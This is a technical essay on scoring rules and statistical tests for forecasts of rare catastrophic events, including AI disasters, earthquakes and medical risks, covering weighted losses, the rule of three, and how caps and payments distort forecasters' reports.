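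Because of this focus, the rule hardly distinguishes between larger probabilities. Only 0.004% of its weight lies above 1%, so reports of 2% and 50% get almost the same score. Merkle and Steyvers suggest calling such rules "practically non-strict". In their example, with *a* = 30 and *b* = 90, a forecaster who always says 85% scores practically the same as one who always says 50%. Such a rule may be acceptable on questions where nobody would honestly report a probability as high as 2%, but not in a tournament that mixes rare events with elections.

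In the 1990s, the decision theorist Robert Winkler proposed asymmetric rules built around a baseline probability, such as the event's long-run frequency. One version starts from the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better. It subtracts the baseline forecast's score, then divides by the largest possible gain from moving away from the baseline in the direction the forecaster chose. A forecast equal to the baseline scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1 whether or not the event happens.

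Suppose the baseline is 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who says zero earns 1 point if nothing happens and loses 1,999 points if the event occurs. If the baseline is also the true probability, saying zero loses 1 point on average and repeating the baseline loses nothing. The rule's weight is constant on each side of the baseline, but almost a million times greater below it than above. The rule therefore separates 1 in 1,000 from zero very well. But because the weight doesn't increase further as probabilities shrink, the rule has the same weakness as the Brier score for probabilities far below the baseline.

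### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating how often a language model produces a particular rare output, in cases where billions of random samples had already shown the approximate frequency. They needed a proper scoring rule that penalised a tenfold error equally at 1 in 100,000 and at 1 in a billion, and that let the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. The score also had to stay finite when a method returned an estimate of exactly zero, as some often did.

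Each existing loss failed at least one of these tests. Squared error shrinks too fast as events become rarer. The Itakura–Saito loss and the squared difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the truth are both infinite for an estimate of zero. The squared difference in logarithms is also not proper. For example, suppose someone thinks a rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The probability that the event happens on the next trial is the average of the two, about 1 in 2,000, but their expected loss is lowest if they report 1 in 10,000.

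Parulekar and Liu's answer is the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which is the expected excess loss of the rule with the weight

(*t* + ε)^(−α)

where ε is a very small positive number. (A Bregman divergence is the mathematical name for this kind of excess.) Without ε, the weight grows without limit as *t* approaches zero, and for α of 1 or more a report of zero can cost an infinite amount. With ε, the weight can never exceed ε^(−α), so the cost of a zero is finite.

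The penalty for an estimate of zero can still be very large. Parulekar and Liu suggest setting ε to a hundredth of the smallest true probability, divided by the largest factor by which the estimates are likely to be wrong. For rates down to one in a billion and errors of up to a factor of ten, ε is one in a trillion. At α = 2, an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event then incurs a loss of 993, while a tenfold underestimate incurs a loss of less than 7. The choice of ε sets the penalty for answering zero, and the theory doesn't determine how large that penalty should be. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, the ranking of methods stayed the same across four orders of magnitude of ε. A much larger ε would fail to give rare disasters more weight, because the weight is almost flat below ε and the loss there behaves like the Brier score.

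The symmetric point at α = 1.5 comes from pairing each price above the true probability with one below it. An overestimate might cross a price *u* times the true probability, and an underestimate might cross a price equal to the true probability divided by *u*. A town misled at the lower price loses 1/*u* as much. The matching range of prices is also 1/*u*² as wide, but the weight there is *u*^(2α) times as great. The lower price therefore contributes *u*^(2α−3) times as much as the higher one. The two contributions are equal when α is 1.5, and above 1.5 an underestimate is always penalized more than an overestimate by the same factor. Adding ε changes this balance slightly, and Parulekar and Liu prove how small ε must be for the result to hold.

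When they average the loss over many events, they multiply each event's loss by *p*^(α−2−γ), where *p* is its true probability. With γ = 0, this cancels the effect of rarity, so a tenfold error counts about equally for every event. They call a positive γ a rarity premium. With γ = 1, an event that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much. The premium leaves the incentive for honesty intact because it depends on the true probability, which the estimate cannot change. A premium that depended on the estimate would distort that incentive.

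A forecasting tournament has no true probabilities to use, but its organisers could get a similar effect by weighting each question before anyone answers it. In Parulekar and Liu's data, the premium also amplifies measurement error. At one in a billion, only about four occurrences are expected in 4.3 billion samples, so the "true" rate has a relative error of about 48%.

For an audit of catastrophic risk, Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 3 to 6 and a γ of 1 to 2, for users who will tolerate many false alarms. These settings are extreme. At α = 3, an estimate of half the true rate gets the same penalty as declaring a very rare event certain. At α = 6, so does an estimate only 20% too low. Both rules are still proper, but among inaccurate methods they can give a better score to one that raises the alarm about everything. Rankings can also change at less extreme settings: two of the methods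 that Parulekar and Liu tested changed places on some models when α rose from 1.5 to 2, because one of them tended to overestimate.

### What tail weight costs when only the outcome is known

A forecast of an AI disaster has no measured rate to compare with, and a scorer sees only whether the disaster happened. For α = 2, the two integrals above give these losses, apart from constants that do not affect the incentives:

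- ln *q* if nothing happens
- 1/*q* + ln *q* if the event happens

The expected loss is *p*/*q* + ln *q*, which is lowest when *q* = *p*, so the rule is strictly proper. But in a year without a disaster, the loss is ln *q*, which falls without limit as *q* approaches zero. A forecaster can therefore make that year's loss as low as they like by reporting a small enough probability. The table shows the losses when the true probability is 1 in 10,000.

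| Report | If nothing happens | If the event happens | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | 993 | −6.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 (honest) | −9.2 | 9,991 | −8.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | 99,988 | −1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | 999,986 | 86.2 |

The honest report has the best average score, but a scorer almost never sees that average. Over 1,000 such questions, there is a 90% chance that none of the events happens. The forecasters then rank from lowest probability to highest, with the worst forecaster in first place. After one year without a catastrophe, the optimist about AI leads the pessimist by 6.9 points, compared with 0.01 under the log score. A single score is mostly luck, because the honest forecaster's loss has a standard deviation of about 100, while a tenfold overestimate raises the average loss by only 1.4.

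Buja and colleagues had identified this boundary. A rule limits the reward in a quiet year only if its α is below 2, and every proposed rule they knew of in 2005 had such a limit. The Itakura–Saito loss has an α of exactly 2. Above 2, the reward grows much faster as the reported probability shrinks. At α = 3, a forecaster who reports 1 in a million earns a million points whenever nothing happens.

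The shift by ε makes these amounts finite, but still too large for any sponsor to collect. If α is 2 and ε is one in a trillion, a forecaster who says zero gets a loss of −26.6 in a quiet year and about a trillion if the event happens.

When the probability is known, the scorer can calculate *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1 directly, so luck doesn't affect the score. Rules with α of 2 or more therefore work better for comparing an estimate with a measured rate than for paying a forecaster based on one outcome.

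The boosting rule is a better candidate if only outcomes are available and the aim is to treat tenfold overestimates and underestimates alike. A forecaster who says 1 in 10,000 loses 0.01 if the event doesn't occur and about 100 if it does, and the loss is never below zero. But the honest forecaster's loss has a standard deviation of about 1, while a tenfold error adds only 0.015 on average.

### The forecaster's dilemma

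Many questions about catastrophe ask how large a loss will be, so the forecast is a probability for every possible size. The public tends to judge such forecasts only after something terrible has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012, and the country's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it, without asking how often they had predicted crises that never came.

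Lerch and colleagues write that if evaluators look only at the disasters, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". They demonstrate this problem, which they call the forecaster's dilemma, with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster knows everything that anyone could know in advance. Another, called the extremist, has the same information but adds 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the informed forecaster's average squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the informed forecaster's error is 2.12 and the extremist's is 1.61. The extremist also ranks first when proper scores are restricted to those outcomes.

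Counting disasters more heavily has the same fault as counting nothing else. If a scorer multiplies the score by *W* whenever the event happens, the best report for someone who believes *p* is

*Wp* / (*Wp* + 1 − *p*)

A scorer who makes disasters count 1,000 times as much therefore gives a forecaster who believes the probability is 1 in 1,000 a reason to report 50%. As *W* grows, the best report approaches 100%. The weight functions described earlier avoid this because they weight levels of probability, regardless of whether the disaster happens.

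### Weighting by the size of the loss

For sizes of loss, the corresponding solution is to attach the weight to a threshold. Any forecast of the loss implies a probability that the loss will exceed a given threshold, such as $10 billion, and the Brier score can grade that probability. Adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard score for forecasts of quantities. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan introduced in 2011, multiplies each Brier score by a weight that depends only on the threshold. It is proper because each of the Brier scores is proper.

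As an example, suppose that in 100 years AI accidents cost $5 billion in each of 50 years, $100 billion in one year and nothing in the other 49. Four forecasters give the same forecast every year:

- The accurate forecaster gives these frequencies.
- The second gets the 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster right but overlooks the smaller accidents.
- The third gives each of the other two outcomes a 50% chance and says that a disaster is impossible.
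- The alarmist always gives a 90% chance of disaster and a 10% chance of no loss.

The table shows their average scores in billions of dollars, and lower is better. The weighted score in the last column counts only thresholds above $10 billion.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all years | CRPS, disaster year only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.19 | 94.3 | 0.891 |
| Overlooks small accidents | 3.44 | 98.0 | 0.891 |
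| Says disaster is impossible | 2.20 | 96.3 | 0.900 |
| Alarmist | 78.2 | 1.0 | 72.2 |

The alarmist wins easily if only the disaster year counts, but loses badly under the threshold-weighted score. That score also ignores the second forecaster's mistake about small accidents, as its user presumably wants, so it is proper but not strictly proper. For users who want the rest of the forecast to count a little, Lerch and colleagues suggest a weight that rises smoothly with the threshold.

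The third row shows a more serious limitation. Denying that a disaster could happen worsens the threshold-weighted score by only 1%, because the score is a sum of Brier scores and weighting large losses doesn't fix the Brier score's weakness with small probabilities. Lerch and colleagues describe a version that adds up log scores instead, which would give the third forecaster an infinite penalty when the disaster happened. A rule for rare and very large losses may therefore need extra weight on both high thresholds and low probabilities.

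Even a well-chosen weight does not extract more evidence from the same data. Lerch and colleagues cite a theorem by Neyman and Pearson about deciding which of two fully specified forecasts is true. Among all tests with the same rate of false alarms, the test most likely to detect the wrong forecast uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to all the data. The difference between the forecasts' ordinary log scores already measures that ratio. In a simulation that compared a correct bell curve with a heavier-tailed alternative, tests based on the unweighted log score were competitive with tests based on weighted scores.

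The theorem assumes that one of the two forecasts is exactly right. If both are wrong, as forecasts of catastrophe usually will be, users can still use a weighted score to judge which is less wrong about the losses they care about.

### The far tail is beyond any proper score

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that expected scores cannot guarantee that a forecast has the right tail. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's summary, the result requires only weak conditions on the scoring rule. For any true distribution and any margin, however small, there is a wrong forecast whose expected score is within that margin of the best possible but which is not tail equivalent to the true distribution. Two distributions are tail equivalent if the ratio between their probabilities of exceeding a given loss approaches a fixed positive number as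 the loss grows.

For example, suppose the true losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1 billion, so that very large losses are extremely unlikely. A forecaster reports the same distribution but adds a one-in-a-billion chance that the loss comes from a second distribution with an infinite mean. The forecaster's expected loss is now infinite, and a regulator who relied on it would pay any price for a safeguard. But the forecast still gives every outcome at least 99.9999999% of its true probability density, so its expected excess log loss is at most about one billionth.

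A threshold-weighted score is also a proper score, so the theorem applies to it. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, strengthened the result and concluded that, for a class of scoring rules, scores are uninformative when neither of two competing forecasts has the right tail. They see "no gain" in using proper scores to judge tail behaviour if the scores can show only whether a forecast has captured the tail. They propose checking calibration in the tail directly, by comparing the forecasts with how often losses exceed high thresholds and by how much. The check works for rainfall and other quantities with long records of extremes, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

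## How many outcomes does it take to tell a good tiny probability from a bad one?

A proper scoring rule gives the true probability the best score on average, but the score from a real record of forecasts can be far from that average. MacKay calculates how far for ordinary questions, using an example in which every event is a coin flip. One forecaster always says 50%, and another is always ten percentage points off. Under the Brier score, the second forecaster beats the first about 16% of the time over 100 questions and about 2% of the time over 400.

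Comparing forecasts of tiny probabilities takes much longer records, because the lower forecast scores better until the first event. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000 per trial, there is still a 37% chance of seeing no event in 10,000 trials. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) points out that proper scores don't always reveal a wrong forecast in the conditions where people use them. It recommends measuring a scoring rule's statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a wrong forecast at a fixed rate of false alarms.

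### The rule of three

The simplest case is a record with no events at all. If the event has probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Any probability above 3/*n* would produce a clean record over *n* trials less than 5% of the time, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who report no complications, provided *n* is above 30. A surgeon with 300 clean operations can rule out only risks above about 1%. Ruling out risks above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials. The airliner standard of one in a billion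 per flight hour requires 3 billion clean hours, 40 times what a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies in 25 years.

The rule gives only an upper bound, so 30,000 trials without an event cannot distinguish a probability of 1 in 100,000 from one in a billion. The bound also assumes that every event is detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking any claim of zero harm for how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. If a monitor catches only half of an AI model's dangerous answers, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*.

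The rule of three gives an upper limit on a risk, which is easily mistaken for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for medical imaging that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule puts the upper limit at 1.8%, although the old agent caused a reaction in only 0.15% of patients. Someone who started from the old agent's risk, and was 95% sure that the new one was at most five times as dangerous, would estimate 0.022% after these 167 cases, with an upper limit of 0.11%. When no events have been observed, the estimate depends heavily on prior beliefs.

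A high guess isn't always cautious either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder came out below 2% with the rule-of-three ceiling as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% with the average of the rates that Winkler and colleagues considered plausible.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding ceilings together gives an even more pessimistic result. Suppose engineers look for ten kinds of failure in the same 3,000 trials and find none. The ceiling for each kind is 1 in 1,000, so the ten add up to 1 in 100. But the trials contained no failure of any kind, so the ceiling for all ten together is also 1 in 1,000.

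### The trials needed for odds of 20 to 1

Choosing between two stated forecasts is a different problem from setting a ceiling. The evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one forecast gave to the whole record divided by the other's. If one forecast is the true probability, the logarithm of this ratio grows on each trial, on average, by the rival's expected excess log loss. An observer who trusted both forecasters equally reaches odds of 20 to 1 when the logarithm reaches ln 20, which is again about 3. The average therefore gets there after

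*n* = ln 20 / (expected excess log loss per trial)

If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the excess is 0.00067 for a rival who says 1 in 1,000 and 0.00014 for one who says 1 in 100,000.

| Rival's forecast | Trials until the average evidence is 20 to 1 | Chance of 20 to 1 or better at that point | Trials for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,500 | 64% | 11,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 21,000 | 35% | 105,000 |

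Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, give nearly the same formula for the average wait until the ratio first reaches a chosen level, with a correction that matters less as the required odds grow. The correction still matters at 20 to 1, because a single event moves the logarithm of the ratio by 2.3.

About 3,300 trials in a row without an event are enough to refute the rival forecast of 1 in 1,000, and each event adds another 2,600 to the number needed. Only events can refute the rival forecast of 1 in 100,000, because trials without one count in its favor. Refuting it takes at least two events within about 17,900 trials. After 21,000 trials, there is still a 12% chance that no event has happened and that this forecast is ahead.

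An observer can check the ratio after every trial without invalidating the test, because if the rival is right, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 to 1 against it is at most 1 in 20. This bound follows from Ville's inequality. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) compares forecasters using e-values, a measure of evidence that rests on the same inequality.

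An error of the same ratio takes more trials to detect when the event is rarer. At one in a billion, the table's 4,500 and 21,000 trials become 450 million and 2.1 billion. One-off annual risks are harder to test because each year supplies only one trial. The pessimist and the optimist about AI disasters put the risk at 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 a year. If the optimist is right and the risk stays constant, the average evidence reaches 20 to 1 in the optimist's favour after about 300 years. If the pessimist is right, the average evidence reaches 20 to 1 in the pessimist's favour after about 51 years, but 60% of 51-year periods would contain no disaster and leave the optimist ahead.

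### How often the scores pick the better earthquake model

Serafini and colleagues studied this problem for earthquake forecasts, which divide a region into thousands of cells and give a probability for each. In their main example, every cell has a 0.001 probability of at least one earthquake. They compared a model that uses that probability with one that uses a third of it. They varied the number of cells from 2,000 to 20,000 and treated the cells as independent.

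A simple ranking always produces a winner, so Serafini and colleagues allowed a third result, "no preference". For each possible number of cells with an earthquake, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the true probability and converted it into an interval for the expected difference in score. They preferred a model only if the whole interval lay on that model's side of zero. The figures for 10,000 cells come from the study, and the same method gives the other rows of this table.

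| Cells | Average number with an earthquake | Brier score picks the true model | Log score picks the true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 13% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 21% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 36% | 53% |

With 10,000 cells, either score picks the wrong model only 0.05% of the time, so when it doesn't pick the right one, the result is almost always no preference. If the lower model is true, each score picks it about 15% of the time. The log score has an advantage at 10,000 cells because it picks the higher model once 12 cells have had an earthquake, while the Brier score does so only at 13.

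This test is stricter than the likelihood ratio, which would favour the true model by at least 20 to 1 in about two-thirds of records with 10,000 cells. The confidence interval allows for both models being wrong, which is the safer assumption for forecasts of catastrophe.

Serafini and colleagues then used a real forecast map of Italy, with 8,993 cells of differing probability. They simulated earthquakes from it 10,000 times to check a common shortcut, which assumes that average score differences follow a bell curve. For the log score, the shortcut's 95% intervals contained the true difference 88% to 96% of the time. The intervals were unreliable for the Brier score, whose differences were skewed and had two peaks.

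### The parimutuel gambling score

More data helps only if the score is proper. An international programme for testing earthquake forecasts, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), had ranked models by a parimutuel gambling score. The models bet against each other on every cell, and the winners take the losers' stakes. If *m* is the average of all the forecasts, a model that reports *q* earns *q*/*m* − 1 if an earthquake happens and (1 − *q*)/(1 − *m*) − 1 if not. When the true probability is *p*, its expected reward is

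(*q* − *m*)(*p* − *m*) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is improper in general. Subtract the expected reward of a model that reports *p* itself, and the other model's lead is

(*q* − *p*)(*p* − *m*) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

With only two models, *m* is halfway between *q* and *p*, so the two brackets have opposite signs and the model that forecasts *p* has the higher expected score. A third model can push the average above *p*, and any forecast below *p* then has a higher expected score than *p* itself. For example, suppose the true probability of an earthquake is 0.001 and the three forecasts are 0, 0.001 and 0.003. The forecast of 0 has an expected score of 0.00033 per cell, four times that of the correct forecast.

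Two-player games don't fix the score's problem if evaluators play each model against a common reference and then compare the winnings. Serafini and colleagues tried this with a reference of 0.005, five times the true probability. With 10,000 cells, the method almost never chose the true model, and it chose the model that was three times too low in 33% of cases. With 20,000 cells, it chose that low model more than half the time.

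### When events come in clusters

All these calculations assume independent trials. Suppose an AI system fails once in 10,000 requests on average, but the failures come in bursts of ten, so a burst starts about once in 100,000 requests. The chance of 30,000 requests without a failure is then 74%, compared with 5% under the rule of three. A single burst would also shift the calculated odds by a factor of 10 billion towards a rival forecast of 1 in 1,000, although it is only one piece of evidence. In the worst case, a million copies of a model share one hidden flaw, and a million trials without a failure provide little more evidence about that flaw than one would.

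Earthquakes cluster too, because large ones trigger others. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) tested forecasts against Italian records from 1901 to 2006. Some forecasts failed when tested with a Poisson distribution of earthquake counts, which suits independent events, but passed with a negative binomial distribution, which allows counts to vary more.

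Serafini and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is false and suggest the Diebold–Mariano test, which estimates how correlated score differences are on nearby dates and widens the margin of error accordingly. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, applied the test to five models of Italian earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above. Each model issued seven-day forecasts for 8,993 cells on 5,514 days, almost 50 million forecasts in all. Because the forecast periods overlap, the 1,834 earthquakes counted include only about 260 distinct ones. The test found no significant difference in score within three of the ten pairs of models, including the pair with the best scores.

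### Why ordinary calibration charts are blind near zero

A calibration chart groups similar forecasts into bins and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of those events that happened. With ten equal bins, forecasts of 5% and 0.01% both fall in the bin from 0 to 10%. Suppose 500 events have a true probability of 5% and another 500 have 0.01%. A forecaster who swaps the two numbers is wrong by a factor of 500 on every question. But the average forecast is 2.5% and about 2.5% of the events happen, so the chart shows perfect calibration.

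A hundred equal bins would expose that forecaster but would still put forecasts of 0.9% and 0.01% in the same bin. Logarithmic bins, such as 1% to 0.1% and 0.1% to 0.01%, separate forecasts by order of magnitude. But checking forecasts of 1 in 10,000 to within a factor of about two still takes roughly ten events, and hence 100,000 forecasts in that bin. If the bin holds 300 forecasts and no events, by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 1%, a hundred times the stated one.

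Brehmer and colleagues use the data to set the bins. They sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and merge neighbouring groups until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. They stretch the axes so that forecasts of 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 are both visible, and they add bands that show how far a calibrated model's observed frequencies could differ from its forecasts by chance. When they multiplied or divided one model's forecasts by four, the chart showed the error clearly. But that model's observed frequency was zero for every forecast up to about 3 in a million, so the chart cannot show how small the true rate is in that range.

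### Pooling different rare events

Few single risks offer 100,000 trials, but a tester can combine forecasts about many different risks. If a tester collects 5,000 forecasts about dam failures, epidemics, bank collapses and other events in particular places and years, each with a true probability near 1 in 1,000, about five of the events will happen. The evidence against a forecaster whose probabilities are all ten times too low would average about 1,100 to 1, although no single question could have revealed the bias.

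The tester should score each question separately, because a model that forecasts too many earthquakes in one region of Italy and too few in another can look good on the total, as Brehmer and colleagues note. A shared cause, such as a financial crisis that brings down many banks, reduces the number of independent trials. A pool of questions mostly tests the forecasts for its most likely events, because each forecast contributes evidence in proportion to the event's probability. It takes 1,000 questions at 1 in a million to provide as much evidence as one question at 1 in 1,000.

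A deeper objection is that skill on such questions may not carry over to catastrophes without precedent. Unlike dam and bank failures, an AI takeover has no past cases from which a forecaster can take a base rate. The Italian earthquake models show that skill can fail to carry over even within one country and one kind of event. The model with the worst overall score did well in quiet periods but worst during the major earthquake sequences of 2009 and 2016. Another generally had the worst scores in weeks without earthquakes and often the best in weeks with them.

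Doubt about whether skill carries over from one subject to another limits what an observer can learn from any record. Suppose a pooled test shows beyond question that one forecaster is better than another at rare events, and the observer sees a 50% chance that this skill carries over to AI catastrophe. If it does not, the two forecasters are equally likely to be the better guide. The observer should then be 75% confident in the first forecaster, or odds of 3 to 1. A longer record would not raise those odds. To reach 20 to 1, the observer would have to be more than 90% sure that the skill carries over. The pooled record is more useful for finding forecasters to distrust, because if someone's probabilities for dam failures and epidemics were ten times too low, there is reason to doubt their forecasts of AI catastrophe too.

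## When do payments, prizes and score limits reward dishonest reports?

A long record of forecasts is evidence about forecasters' judgment only if they reported what they believed. A strictly proper scoring rule gives them a reason to do so, provided that the organiser applies it unaltered and they want the best average score. Organisers often cap the penalties or give the whole prize to the top scorer, and either change can make a false report the forecaster's best choice when the probability is near zero.

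### Two ways to cap the log score

Organisers usually avoid the log score's infinite penalty by choosing a small number, such as 1 in 1,000, and applying it in one of two ways that look almost identical in code.

An organiser can clip the report, so that any forecast below 1 in 1,000 is scored as 1 in 1,000 whether or not the event happens. Or the organiser can leave the forecast as reported but set a floor of 0.001 on the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so that the score is never worse than ln 0.001 if the event happens. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who reported zero gets no penalty under the floor, but under clipping gets the small penalty for a forecast of 1 in 1,000.

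The table shows what a forecaster would forfeit on average, at $250 a bit, if the true probability is 1 in 10,000.

| Report | No cap | Clipped report | Floored outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 61.0 cents | 24.9 cents |
| 1 in 100,000 | 41.9 cents | 61.0 cents | 25.3 cents |
| 1 in 10,000 (honest) | 36.8 cents | 61.0 cents | 28.5 cents |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61.0 cents | 61.0 cents | 61.0 cents |

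Clipping leaves the rule proper but not strictly proper, since a forecaster gains nothing by working out whether the probability is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in a billion.

The floor makes the rule improper. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the true probability *p* is below the floor, a report of zero beats the truth on average by −(1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly *p*. Every report below the floor receives the same penalty if the event happens, so the report affects only the small penalty if it doesn't, and a report of zero avoids that penalty. In the table, zero beats honesty by 3.6 cents, which is 3,600 times the amount by which the Brier score favours honesty over zero with $1,000 at stake.

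The problem also affects probabilities slightly above the floor. With a floor of ε, a report of zero has an expected score of *p* ln ε, and an honest report above the floor has about *p* ln *p* − *p*. Reporting zero therefore has the higher expected score whenever *p* is below about 2.7 times ε. With a floor of 1 in 1,000, someone who believes the probability is 1 in 400 expects to score better by reporting zero. For their main experiments, Ye and colleagues, who train language models to forecast, used the Brier score, which needs no floor.

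Metaculus, a public forecasting site, limits the reports themselves. According to its *Scores FAQ*, forecasts on yes-or-no questions must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%. This has the same effect on incentives as clipping, and it also changes the public record. The pessimist about AI disasters, who believes the chance is 1 in 100, could enter 1%, but the optimist, who believes it is 1 in 100,000, could enter nothing below 0.1%, so their thousandfold disagreement would be recorded as tenfold.

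### Early endings and wrong answers

Averaging a forecaster's scores over the time a question was open can also reward dishonest reports, because a disaster can settle the question early but a "no" has to wait for the deadline. Suppose a question runs for two years, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster in each. If a disaster comes at the end of the first year, the first year's forecast counts for the whole average. Otherwise it counts for half. The first-year report with the best expected score is then about 3 in 1,000, although an honest forecaster would report 2 in 1,000. Metaculus removes this incentive by averaging over the whole scheduled period and giving a score of zero for any time left after an early ending.

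Mistakes in recording outcomes also distort reports. Paleka and colleagues show that when outcomes are recorded wrongly at a constant rate, forecasts kept away from 0 and 1 can get a better log score than the true probabilities. If an organiser records 1% of outcomes wrongly, an event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 1.01% chance of being recorded as a "yes". Any strictly proper rule then gives the best expected score to a report of 1.01%, about a hundred times the forecaster's probability for the event itself.

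### Risk aversion and outside stakes

The proof that a rule is proper assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the forecaster whatever happens. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, a working paper that a journal published in 2013, drop this assumption. Write *v*₁ for the value of an extra dollar if the event happens and *v*₀ for its value if not. Under any smooth proper rule, the best report *q* for someone who believes *p* satisfies

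*q*/(1 − *q*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *v*₁/*v*₀

For a tiny probability, the best report is therefore the true belief multiplied by *v*₁/*v*₀. Risk-averse people value an extra dollar more when they are poorer, and someone who gave a small probability is poorer if the event happens. They therefore do best to report too high a number. (For likely events the bias runs the other way, so under the standard rules reports move towards 50%.)

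Suppose a forecaster has $1,000 at stake under the Brier score and another $1,000 in savings, and values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to their wealth. If the event happened, they would lose almost the whole stake, or about half their wealth. If they think its probability is 1 in 10,000, their best report is about 2 in 10,000. With savings of $100,000, they would overstate the probability by only about 1%.

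A forecaster's outside stakes can matter far more. Suppose the same person has $100,000 and would lose $90,000 of it in the disaster. An extra dollar would be worth about ten times as much to them afterward, so the report that serves them best is about 1 in 1,000. The forecast payment acts as a small amount of insurance. Someone who would profit from the event has a reason to report too low a probability. Someone who could never collect a payment after the event has a reason to report zero.

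A forecaster who can also bet on the event may stop revealing their belief. If a winning bet pays *k* dollars for each dollar staked, the forecaster will raise the stake until another dollar is no longer worth betting, which happens when *p* × *k* × *v*₁ = (1 − *p*) × *v*₀. Putting this into the formula above gives *q* = 1/(1 + *k*), which does not depend on *p*. A forecaster who can bet at 999 to 1 would report 1 in 1,000 for a whole range of beliefs, as long as their best bet is above zero and below the maximum allowed.

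Armantier and Treich show that smaller payments can strengthen or weaken the bias, depending on how a person's risk aversion changes with income.

They tested these predictions on 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso. For each of 30 events in the roll of two ten-sided dice, participants chose from a table of payments based on the Brier score. The largest payment was about $9 in the basic version and about $88 in another, slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary. Participants overstated low probabilities and understated high ones, and the higher payments made this bias significantly larger. Hypothetical payments made it smaller, though the answers were noisier. Participants reported lower probabilities when they would receive a bonus if the event happened, as predicted, and those who bet more on an event gave more biased probabilities for it.

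Risk aversion cannot be the whole explanation, because the bias was larger when the probabilities were harder to work out. The rarest event in the experiment had a probability of 3%, so the size of these effects at 1 in 10,000 is unknown.

### Paying in chances to win

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, propose a way to reward honest reports even when forecasters are risk-averse. The forecaster can win only one fixed prize, and a better score raises the chance of winning it. In the version based on the Brier score, the organiser draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays the prize if the forecaster's Brier score is below it. The chance of winning is therefore 1 minus the Brier score. An honest report gives the highest chance of winning, so it is the best choice for anyone who prefers winning to losing, however much they dislike risk.

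The proof works only if the loss has an upper limit, so the log score must be capped first. The method also doesn't help when the forecaster has an outside stake in the event. Hossain and Okui cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can solve that problem unless its designer knows exactly how the forecaster values money.

In Hossain and Okui's own experiment, reports were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule than under the ordinary quadratic rule. Economists widely adopted the method. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson asked whether people reported honestly because of its incentives.

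Their participants, students in Pittsburgh, had to state the chance that a randomly chosen urn was the red one. The screen had already shown them the answer, for example 2 in 10, so an honest participant only had to repeat it. Everyone learned that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning the $8 prize. Groups of about 60 people then received different amounts of further information.

| What participants knew about the payment | False reports | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
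|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also a description of the rule in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Also the chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
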